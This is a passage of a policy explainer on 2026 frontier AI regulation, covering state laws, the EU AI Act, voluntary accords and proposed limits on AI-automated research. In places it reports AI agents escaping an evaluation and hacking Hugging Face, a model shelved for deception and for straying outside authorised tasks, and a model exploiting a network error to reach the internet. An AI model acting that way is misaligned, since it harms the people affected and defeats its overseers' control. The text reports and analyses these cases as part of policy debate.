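In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours can start once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a company can't wait for a full internal investigation. Both states also require large developers to file a statement naming their main owners and contacts before they build or operate a frontier model there.

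### Europe's more detailed version

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to evaluate the models, protect them against theft, reduce severe risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how to meet these duties. Companies that don't sign it must show by other means that they comply with the Act.

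Signatories write a safety framework, much as they would in California, but have less freedom over its contents. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes a requirement that developers define measurable tiers of risk by what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. SB 53 says only that a company's thresholds "may include" several tiers.

The European Commission also has more authority than any of the three states. Under the Act, it can demand documents, conduct its own evaluation of a model and require the developer to restrict or withdraw it. The original timetable brought these enforcement powers into effect in August 2026. The amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025 mainly concerned other parts of the Act, for example by delaying the deadlines for high-risk uses like hiring. They would have kept the basic duties on frontier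 developers.

### California's first year

Of the state laws, only California's has been in force long enough to leave much of a record. It does not require an audit, so its first year is better evidence about publishing plans than about having outsiders check them.

The clearest dispute over compliance concerns OpenAI. In May 2026 the company published its Frontier Governance Framework, which SB 53 required. In it, OpenAI promised to assess each new model for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and to give it a risk tier from one to three in each category. But the company assigned no tiers to the models it released in June, July and September, according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini and Nolan, 2026). The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleged at least three violations of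 the law during the year.

OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it calls the foundation of its approach, and had published the results. That may be a reasonable answer for cyberattacks, where OpenAI gave Astra its highest rating. It is less convincing for loss of control, a danger that OpenAI's own agents had demonstrated in July but that the Preparedness Framework doesn't assess. Even if OpenAI assessed that danger privately, SB 53 appears to require it to publish a summary. A court would have to decide whether the omission was a violation.

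The law did worse on incidents. When those agents broke into Hugging Face, the state said the attack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Under the law's definitions, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but only if it involves more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The law also covers models that deceive their developer to get round its controls, but it excludes tests designed to provoke such behaviour and requires the episode to show a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

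The attack may fit this last category. The office of California Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says it is unclear whether any incident of the past year was reportable, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026). Companies have disclosed dozens of loss-of-control incidents in recent months, so this uncertainty is a serious problem for a law meant to gather evidence. Near misses are among the most useful incidents for a regulator to learn about because they reveal weaknesses before anyone gets hurt, but the law lets companies decide whether to report most of them.

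OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen it. It wanted the law to make developers monitor for serious incidents while training and evaluating models, and improve cybersecurity throughout development. Quiroz-Gutierrez also reported the worry that such rules would protect OpenAI's lead, since rivals might struggle to afford them. OpenAI said its own new safeguards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. But a rule isn't bad just because a company has an interest in it, and the law's revenue threshold exempts small companies from the heaviest duties.

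Employees could also provide evidence, but Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed the law's whistleblower protections. The new protections apply to staff whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. A product engineer who discovered a cover-up by chance would have to rely on California's older whistleblower law.

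The public will find it hard to judge how much officials have learned, because incident reports and summaries of internal risks are exempt from the state's public records law. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce annual reports on incidents, but these will contain only anonymised, aggregated information. The Carnegie report, which supports the law, says California still needs to strengthen outside evaluation and make sure the government hears enough about serious incidents. Andrew Doris of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, said SB 53 "may have made Californians somewhat safer, but certainly not safe".

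### Holding companies to their own standards

Critics object that a company can write a weak plan and then comply with it. Heron's unrestricted version failed the government's biology test because it raised people's scores by 25 percentage points, and the limit was five. Under SB 53, the company could set its own limit at 30 points, publish it, and pass. It could also start with a limit of five, see the result, and raise the limit to 30, if it published the change and a justification within 30 days.

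Defenders accept that the company chooses the standard, but they think publication and legal force make the choice matter. Before SB 53, a developer that ignored its framework risked only bad publicity, but now it also risks a penalty. Publication lets biologists criticize a 30-point limit as reckless, customers compare it with a rival's, and legislators use the best company's limit as a model for everyone. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow.

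The dispute over OpenAI's risk tiers gives this reply some support. A small nonprofit with no special access compared two sets of published documents and found a promise that the company did not appear to have kept. Without SB 53, that would have been an embarrassment at most. But the case also suggests that making promises legally binding gives companies a reason to make fewer and vaguer ones, because it is harder to prove that a company broke a promise of "appropriate safeguards" than a promise to give every model a numbered tier.

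Audits like those Illinois requires would only partly solve this problem. An auditor might discover that Heron's developer had skipped a test or hidden a bad result, which outsiders could not learn from its website. But the auditor checks only compliance with the law and the company's framework, so a developer that faithfully followed a lax plan could get a clean report. New York's demand for detail and Europe's requirement for measurable tiers should help more with vagueness, especially if New York's new office writes strict rules. None of these measures sets a maximum acceptable risk.

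The objection therefore seems right about safety standards, but it is a weaker argument for abandoning disclosure. A state could keep company-written plans for hazards that nobody yet knows how to measure, and set a minimum standard where experts broadly agree. California is moving in that direction, though slowly on outside checks. A recent law, SB 813, creates a system of state-approved auditors but doesn't require developers to use them, according to Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*. In September, Newsom ordered officials to study compulsory verification, auditors embedded in companies and emergency shutdown powers. In a November report, his administration suggested baseline safety standards and a "kill switch", both of which were in the bill he vetoed in 2024.

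On 7 December, Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, which would lower the catastrophic-risk threshold from 50 deaths or serious injuries to one and require companies to disclose loss-of-control incidents. Mowshowitz (2026), a critic of the industry's safety record, thinks in *RTFB* that it would bring SB 53 closer to what the law should have been. The reporting changes fit "trust but verify" well, since they would supply evidence that SB 53 does not. The bill would also let a state agency shut down models in an emergency, an important decision that would no longer be left to the company.

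## Voluntary commitments and existing law

A legislature can take years to change a law, while developers release new models every few months. This is one reason the Trump administration, the British government and some independent sceptics prefer voluntary commitments and existing law. They argue that a government writing detailed rules now will probably choose the wrong ones, and that it can get much of what it wants sooner by asking developers. Few of them claim that frontier models are harmless.

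In September 2026, Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, told reporters that principles for AI legislation set out by a House task force less than two years before had already been "rendered obsolete", partly by technical progress, as Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. California's SB 53 may also be out of date. Less than a year after the state enacted it, officials concluded that the attack on Hugging Face fell below its reporting threshold. A company can replace a test in the week it stops being useful, but if a statute names the test, developers must keep running it until legislators agree on a new one. A law can leave such details to an agency, as New York's does, but required consultation and lawsuits from companies can delay agencies too.

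Voluntary arrangements have at least been quick. President Trump ordered officials to design a testing framework in June 2026, and they finished it in two months. Six companies signed a safety accord in September and have promised to hire external auditors by the end of December. By comparison, most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after Congress passed it, and Illinois will not begin compulsory audits until 2028.

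The administration also thinks regulation would make the country lose its lead. In his June order, Trump credited American success partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". Vice President JD Vance praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Senator Ted Cruz has long made a similar argument, and his SANDBOX Act of 2025 would let companies apply for temporary waivers from federal rules that obstruct an AI product. But he also spent part of 2026 negotiating a bill that would have let the government block some unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws. He may care as much about sparing companies differing state rules as about sparing them federal ones.

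### Thirty days with the government

The testing framework comes from the White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It concerns one dangerous capability, hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests to decide whether a model is good enough at hacking to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask for this decision while the model is still in development.

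If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other "trusted partners", which the company and the government choose together. These partners might include firms that run critical infrastructure. A bank or water company could use the model to find and repair flaws in its own software before attackers use the same model to exploit them. The order also set up a clearinghouse to coordinate the repairs.

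This process is narrow. If Heron, the imaginary model from the earlier sections, were only average at hacking, the NSA would have no reason to designate it, and the process might never reach its biology problem. Even if Heron were covered and did badly, the order gives officials no power to stop its release and rules out using the framework as the basis for a compulsory licence, preclearance or permit.

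An official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. CBS News reported that the White House had still not published it on 10 September. Officials had shown it to selected technology companies but generally left out smaller and open-source developers, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). More than 25 organisations from the political left and right asked for it to be published.

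Some secrecy is reasonable, because developers who knew the NSA's test questions could train a model to do well or badly on them. But the White House could publish the procedure without the questions. Until it does, outsiders cannot tell what a company has to hand over, or what officials do if they dislike the results.

### A developer's freedom to refuse

No law requires a developer to take part in this review, and the administration has announced no penalty for staying out. Refusing may still be difficult in practice, because the federal government is a large customer for AI and controls the export of advanced chips, so a company has a lot to lose by antagonizing it.

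An informal request from Washington can affect how Britain tests AI models. The Trump administration had asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute before release. It reversed that request in October, according to a Telegraph story relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The same month, the administration's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", as Stan reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026).

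Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act would in effect turn the administration's current approach into law. If they are right, large developers already face something like an approval process, but without a published standard or a right of appeal. That would weaken one of the main arguments for the voluntary approach, that it spares companies from officials' discretion, and the review would have more force than its critics assume. On the public evidence, the review is voluntary in law but probably less so in practice for a company that depends on the government's goodwill.

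### The September accord

On 29 September, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also called the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, now part of SpaceX. Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, 2026). Microsoft, which has since called for compulsory testing, did not sign.

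The accord is two pages long and has four points, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as layers of control. It originally had no dates. The companies agreed some dates with the task force on 3 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

| What each company should have | What it should do | Dates agreed on 3 December |
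|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and prevent unintended hacking | Roadmap by 31 December 2026, minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| An internal checking team | Make sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
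| An independent external auditor or evaluator | Assess whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026, with no date for finishing the work |
| An independent board committee | Receive reports from all of these people and make sure the company fixes any problems | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

"Alignment" here means how far a model's behaviour matches what its developer intends. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, and accepted that turning the commitments into law might eventually make sense.

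On paper, this goes further than SB 53 in one respect, because California doesn't require an audit. It also applies to models in training, where several of this year's incidents began. But each company decides what its controls should achieve. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026) that this leaves companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. As in Illinois, a company with lax controls could pass its audit, but Illinois requires it to publish a summary.

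Trump called the accord "morally binding". He also said that the models were too complex for outsiders to examine easily, even though the accord depends partly on outside auditors. Some signatories seem to want more. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the accord "a start". OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* lists voluntary commitments and the company's work with the government's testing centre among the building blocks of a future federal system.

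### Laws that already apply

Existing law already covers some harmful uses of AI. If a bank uses a model that rejects loan applicants because of their race, lending law applies regardless of the software. Someone who uses a model to break into a hospital's computers commits a crime. In the June order, Trump told the attorney general to prioritise such cases under the statutes on hacking, identity fraud and wire fraud.

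Ben Lorica, a technology writer who puts a low probability on an AI catastrophe, says his default is to govern AI through each industry's existing laws. Some campaigners want to pause recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (Lorica, 2026), Lorica says he isn't sure what a pause would prohibit without a clear definition. He asks whether it would apply to an engineer who uses a coding agent to tidy up a training program, or to an agent that runs experiments and picks the best result.

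But Lorica doesn't think existing law is enough on its own. He would support concrete security requirements for training, monitoring for unauthorised agent activity and compulsory reports of serious incidents. Laws about particular uses help least in these areas, because a model that escapes during training hasn't yet been put to a use that an industry regulator would oversee.

Hacking law is also hard to apply to accidents. The main federal statute generally requires someone to have accessed a computer intentionally. A criminal who tells a model to break in clearly meets that test, but engineers whose agents got out of an evaluation may not. In a class action over the attack on Hugging Face, the plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of violating California's computer fraud law and argue that the agents' autonomy doesn't excuse the company. If they win, the case for relying on existing law will be much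 stronger. Anthropic warned potential investors in September of "significant and unpredictable legal claims".

The threat of lawsuits can make a company careful before anyone gets hurt. It works less well for the worst disasters, because the damage could exceed everything the company owns. Insurance might help, but Lorica doubts that insurers have enough history to price the risk.

### Britain's objection to acting alone

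In Doha on 5 December, Blaise Metreweli, the head of the British intelligence service MI6, asked developers "from Silicon Valley to Shanghai" to allow independent testing before release, according to *UK spy chief seeks AI crisis hotlines with China* (Lin, 2026). The next day, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that he opposed making such tests compulsory.

Reynolds did not dispute the danger, but he argued that a British law could do little to restrain American and Chinese developers and might leave Britain without access to their products, including the ones it needs for defence. He said such a law was "not something any one country could pass" (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*). For now, he would rely on sector regulators (EconoTimes, 2026, *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight*). The government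 hopes to agree common safeguards, which it calls the Manchester Compact, during its G20 presidency in 2027. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, has kept open the option of acting before those talks finish (Business Quarter, 2026, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*).

The worry about access has some basis. When Google opened its Bard chatbot to more than 180 countries in May 2023, it left out the European Union, where the Irish privacy regulator had questions about the product, until July. Britain is a smaller market than the EU, so a company might be more willing to skip it. Still, a two-month delay is a minor drawback if the regulator's questions were justified.

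Reynolds's argument is less convincing for testing than for regulation in general. The leading developers already give Britain's institute early access to some models, so a legal duty to do so would add little work for those that cooperate. The American request to withhold models put that access at risk even though no British law had provoked it. Britain can lose access with or without a law, and a voluntary arrangement gives it no legal claim to get the access back.

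### What mandatory rules cost

Rules for frontier models are too new to have produced good data on costs, so most of the argument relies on comparisons. The direct cost of testing looks small. Business Quarter puts the AI Security Institute's annual funding at £80 million and reports Metreweli's estimate that the world spends more than £2 trillion a year on AI. The institute therefore receives about £1 for every £25,000 spent on AI. If the five or so frontier developers had to fund an institute of that size, each would pay about £16 million a year.

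Delay could cost far more than the evaluation itself. In the made-up example from the section on government approval, a three-month delay cost a developer $500 million in lost sales, or about $5.6 million a day. At that rate, four days of delay would cost more than a generous $20 million evaluation. A 30-day government review would cost about $170 million, and a six-month review would cost $1 billion. Delay also hurts customers. If a new model is unusually good at finding flaws in software, every month of delay leaves those flaws open to attackers who may be using other tools. Critics of drug regulation have made a similar complaint about patients who wait for useful drugs.

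Supporters of mandatory testing can reply that most of this delay is avoidable. Evaluators who start during training can finish much of their work before the model is ready to sell, and a law can set deadlines for a decision, though these help only if the regulator has enough staff to meet them. Lorica, despite his scepticism, thinks short delays to complete safety tests are a reasonable compromise.

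The best evidence on market concentration comes from privacy law. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked the outside technology suppliers that more than 27,000 websites used when the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in 2018. Within a week, the sites' use of suppliers for EU visitors fell by 15%. The sites were more likely to drop small suppliers, so the market became 17% more concentrated, and Google and Facebook gained share. The overall effect had faded by the end of the year, but it lasted in advertising, the category that regulators watched most closely.

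That warning is fair for AI rules too, but the comparison isn't exact. The privacy law applied to firms of every size, whereas the state AI laws exempt small developers from their heaviest duties. Few companies build frontier models, so rules could hardly concentrate the market much further. The main risk is to new entrants, which would have to build compliance departments just as they began to compete. Voluntary arrangements can also favour large companies, as the unpublished August framework did when officials showed it mainly to them.

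### Holding back without a rule

Perhaps the best example of the voluntary approach is OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which no regulator had ordered it to do. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October, but it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. A Reuters story, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. Lorica recounts that OpenAI also paused some training that month after an internal model exploited a network error to get limited access to the internet.

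These decisions show that a company can put safety ahead of a release date, but they are weaker evidence of what it would do if the delay were long. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so it went without a new flagship for only weeks. When the company made these decisions, SB 53 was in force, the attack on Hugging Face had brought a lawsuit, and Congress was discussing a power to block models. A company may be more careful when it wants to persuade legislators that they don't need to act.

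On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first, withheld their methods and did not name the affected algorithms, according to their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They also brought forward their own move to newer standards. This cooperation dealt with a danger that legislators had not foreseen. None of the state laws appears to require a company to report such a discovery, and a rule written a year ago would probably not have mentioned it.

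But two companies made the discovery independently, so a third may well make it too, and that company might not have signed any voluntary commitments. Voluntary disclosure protects the public only if every developer that makes the discovery behaves as well as these two did.

On the day of the September accord, The New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before its agents broke into Hugging Face. According to emails the newspaper saw, executives had pressed for faster testing, and the proper security checks did not take place. Companies have also only partly kept earlier promises. Several that made the Seoul commitments had still not published a safety framework by the 2025 survey.

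Some employees have concluded that their companies cannot police themselves. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81*. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned soon after and called the company's culture "broken", according to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* by Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when necessary. Two resignations from companies with thousands of staff don't prove that either company is reckless. But Robinson's job gave him a close view of what OpenAI told the public about safety, and the public depends heavily on people like him when safety commitments are voluntary.

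When asked about a former Anthropic researcher's warning, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, accepted that the risks had grown and said countries must build up their defences (Stan, 2026, *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI*). He did not think testing would be enough. Better defences would help against careless companies as well as criminals, but would not give those companies a reason to be more careful.

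The accord's first deadline is 31 December. If any of the six companies has not hired an auditor by then, the White House can criticise the company publicly or pressure it privately, but has announced no penalty.

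## Limits on how fast AI is developed

Long before customers see a new model, its developer can use it to help build the next one. The new model writes code and runs experiments, so its successor arrives sooner and speeds up the work again. People who want to limit the pace of AI therefore think rules about release come too late. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* describes how this could lead to full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor.

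Suppose Heron, the imaginary model from earlier sections, helps its developer build Heron 2 in six months, and each later generation takes half as long as the one before. Heron 3 arrives three months after Heron 2, and Heron 4 six weeks after that. However many generations there are, the intervals never total more than a year (6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 12 months). A regulator that needs three months to test a model would finish testing Heron 2 on the day Heron 3 appeared, and would never catch up. Real progress could not follow this series for long, because training needs chips, electricity and time. But even a few such steps would be too fast for most of the institutions described in earlier sections.

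All of this could happen without a developer releasing any model. The world's most dangerous model might be one that only its developer's staff had used, and it would have access to the company's code and help train its successor. Anthropic warns in its essay that the rare misbehaviour of today's models could compound as models build their successors, until people lose control of them.

### How much AI already speeds up AI research

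By May 2026, Anthropic's Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, and its typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure only quantity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with the newest model as without any AI. Anthropic thinks that figure is also somewhat high.

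Models seem to be worse at deciding what to work on. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, gave its models the work up to that point and had them suggest a next step. A second model, which was shown how the session ended, rated the best model's suggestion above the human's 64% of the time. In another 127 cases, where the human had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time.

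This weakness matters because of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process that aren't sped up limit how fast the whole can go. Suppose a researcher spends 80% of their time running experiments and 20% choosing them. If AI runs the experiments ten times faster, research goes about 3.6 times faster. If AI runs them instantly, research still goes only five times faster. A runaway process would require AI to choose the experiments as well. At Anthropic, human review of code has already become a bottleneck.

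The best outside evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, whose staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how they analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when they included other companies' models. They were confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. But outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

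METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a similar result from a small pilot. Researchers had eight hours to make a training program run faster, with help from one of two Anthropic models assigned at random. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved with Opus 4.6 in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. However, the pilot covered only one narrow task with a clear measure of success.

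Google DeepMind gave a different account in October. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the lab reported that its progress had not accelerated significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code, and that a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. It credited its latest model's unusually high score to more computing power and investment. Yet in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the lab, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*). The two companies may simply differ, but Google DeepMind's two statements are hard to reconcile unless something changed within weeks or Kavukcuoglu was using the term loosely.

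The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sharply shortened its forecasts in November. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), all the contributors expected that, without a substantial deliberate slowdown, AI that could replace the best human AI researchers would arrive in 2027. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one company, so the forecast shouldn't count as independent confirmation of that speedup.

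AI is probably speeding up AI research, perhaps substantially at Anthropic, but nobody has shown that the process can run without people. The evidence may also get worse as models improve. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the relevant abilities are becoming harder to measure. This would make it harder to limit their growth by law.

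### Building the means to slow down

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The statement asks the US government to back international work on the technology and institutions that the world would need to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research. It doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet. The signatories argue that competitive pressure keeps any company or country from slowing down alone, and that the world has no way to slow down together.

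Creating those means would require agreement on what to measure. Candidates include how much computation companies devote to AI research, how much of that research runs without people, and how quickly models improve. One possible measure of improvement is pretraining loss, which shows how badly a model predicts the next token. A lower loss usually means a more capable model. Anthropic has shared relative figures for its own models, and in *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomes the measure as one of several. Pretraining loss would not be enough alone, because it would miss the growing share of progress that comes from post-training.

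The statement does not specify who should be able to order a slowdown. A House bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, responds to the statement. According to Rep. Whitesides's office, it would direct CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, to track the extent to which AI systems research and develop later models on their own. This would help a government anticipate an acceleration, but the government would need separate authority to respond. Anthropic's essay adds that a credible pause needs rules for what triggers it, what ends it and who settles disputes.

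This proposal is the easiest to support because it commits nobody to a slowdown, but the tools may not be ready in time. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed but wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

### Binding limits on automated research

The SAFE AI Act would let CAISI directly limit how fast AI is developed. CAISI could make a developer set and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development. For example, it might limit how much a model could improve on an agreed set of tests within a year, or how much computation the company could use to train it. It could also require specified levels of meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The bill leaves the agency to set the numbers, which is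 sensible while the measures are so uncertain, but it would give a small office great influence over a very large industry.

Microsoft proposes graduated boundaries based mainly on AI's autonomy. An engineer who uses AI to test her own ideas could work much as before. Safeguards and limits would tighten as models became more capable and did more of the work. The strictest would apply to AI that drives successive rounds of improvement without meaningful human oversight. Governments would set the boundaries, so a regulator would have to determine who was actually directing the research, which is harder than counting chips.

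California's SB 27, which state senator Josh Becker introduced on 7 December, is more concrete. From April 2027 it would limit the share of its computing power that a very large developer could use for frontier AI research, including training, experiments and running agents. It would also stop the developer from using a new model to automate that research until a set period after the model's parameters last changed. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, explain that the developer could still train and evaluate the model, serve it to customers or use it for safety and security during the delay. They work at the AI Futures Project and have advised one of the bill's co-sponsors. Mowshowitz, who also supports the bill, expects "some very good objections" to its main provisions.

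One objection is that the cap would let a company use more chips for research as its total grew. If the cap were 40%, a company with a million chips could use 400,000 for research, or 800,000 if it doubled its total. The cap would make a developer slower than it could otherwise be, but its progress might still accelerate, and the richest companies would still have the most computing for research. The government would be able to adjust the limits over time, so it could tighten the cap in response.

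Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a version of the delay. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors, although he had recommended 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The wait sets a minimum length for each cycle of self-improvement, so at most 26 generations can fit into a year with a 14-day wait, six with 60 days and four with 90. Developers currently take months to build a new generation, so 14 days will barely slow them. The wait would matter if the cycle shrank to days, which is the runaway self-improvement Amodei wants to prevent. He says the wait may get longer.

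He also delayed the start of training for Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks, to January. The company moved staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. This is some evidence that a developer can use extra time well. However, Anthropic chose the delay and can end it, unlike a company under a legal limit.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has suggested a stricter rule that would forbid developers to use a model for internal AI research until it is public. Everyone would then know roughly what models the leading companies had. But a company might release a dangerous model early to start using it for research. Lorica also doubts that months of public use would reveal the risks of giving the model access to a company's research tools and training systems.

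### Prohibition until it is safe

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build such AI safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. Its signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI.

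Another signatory, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said the proposal simply required adequate safety measures for a technology whose own developers say it could cause human extinction, and that he did not see it as a ban in the usual sense. On this view, the developer has to show that superintelligence is safe, rather than a regulator having to prove that it is dangerous. This is the proposal's main attraction, since by the time anyone could prove the danger it might be too late to act.

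Opinion polls could measure public support, but scientific consensus is harder to establish, and the statement names no body to decide when either condition has been met. No one can tell in advance which training run would produce superintelligence, so a law would have to prohibit an earlier step. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, chose self-improvement. His planned Human Control Over AI Act would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards existed and would add criminal penalties, according to *'Civilizational extinction risk': Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act* (Stan, 2026). A new California bill, SB 11, would impose an outright moratorium.

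Amodei supports speed limits but opposes a pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it believed otherwise. Supporters of prohibition can fairly answer that this leaves the judgement to a company with much to lose by stopping.

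### What counts as self-improvement

Lorica's objection that nobody has defined self-improvement clearly enough to ban it applies most strongly to Khanna's approach. He distinguishes an AI that makes one bounded improvement from an AI that improves the process for generating further improvements. The difference is clear in principle, but ordinary work constantly fits both descriptions. An agent that speeds up a training program has made one improvement that also benefits every later experiment using the program. In June 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology listed metrics for recursive self-improvement among the tools regulators would need but did not yet have.

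A law can avoid part of this problem by limiting things that are easier to check. Under SB 27, an inspector would check when Heron's parameters last changed and whether staff had used it for AI research before the required delay ended, without having to decide whether Heron was improving itself. The company could still label a research project as security work, which is allowed during the delay, but inspectors with access to its computing records could investigate suspicious cases.

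Human oversight is easier to fake. An engineer who approves 500 changes a day can be counted as having reviewed them all, and Google DeepMind's figure of 88% could include both detailed redesigns and one-sentence instructions. A useful rule would have to require that reviewers have the time and information to reject bad work, and perhaps that they be tested with deliberate errors.

Limits on self-improvement might also address the wrong danger. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2026), the legal scholar Peter Salib argues that an AI with its own goals would have reason to avoid creating a more capable successor, which might not share those goals. He worries that attention to unlikely dangers will distract people from more serious ones. His argument is a reasonable challenge to scenarios in which a model secretly rebuilds itself, but it applies less to the acceleration that METR studied,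 since Anthropic's staff told the models to help.

### Slowing down while rivals continue

Anthropic's essay acknowledges that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it lets the least cautious developers catch up. If American companies paused for a year and Chinese ones did not, the most capable model might belong to a developer with weaker safeguards. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes the alternative, a coordinated slowdown, as an extremely complex form of arms control.

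This objection is stronger the longer the slowdown lasts. A country whose developers are eight months ahead can spend two months on safety and remain ahead, but it cannot do so with every generation of models unless its rivals slow down too. Amodei would protect the lead by keeping export controls on advanced chips while the United States pursues safety cooperation with China. A lead is also worth less if the danger is loss of control, because a country does not benefit from being the first to build a model it cannot stop.

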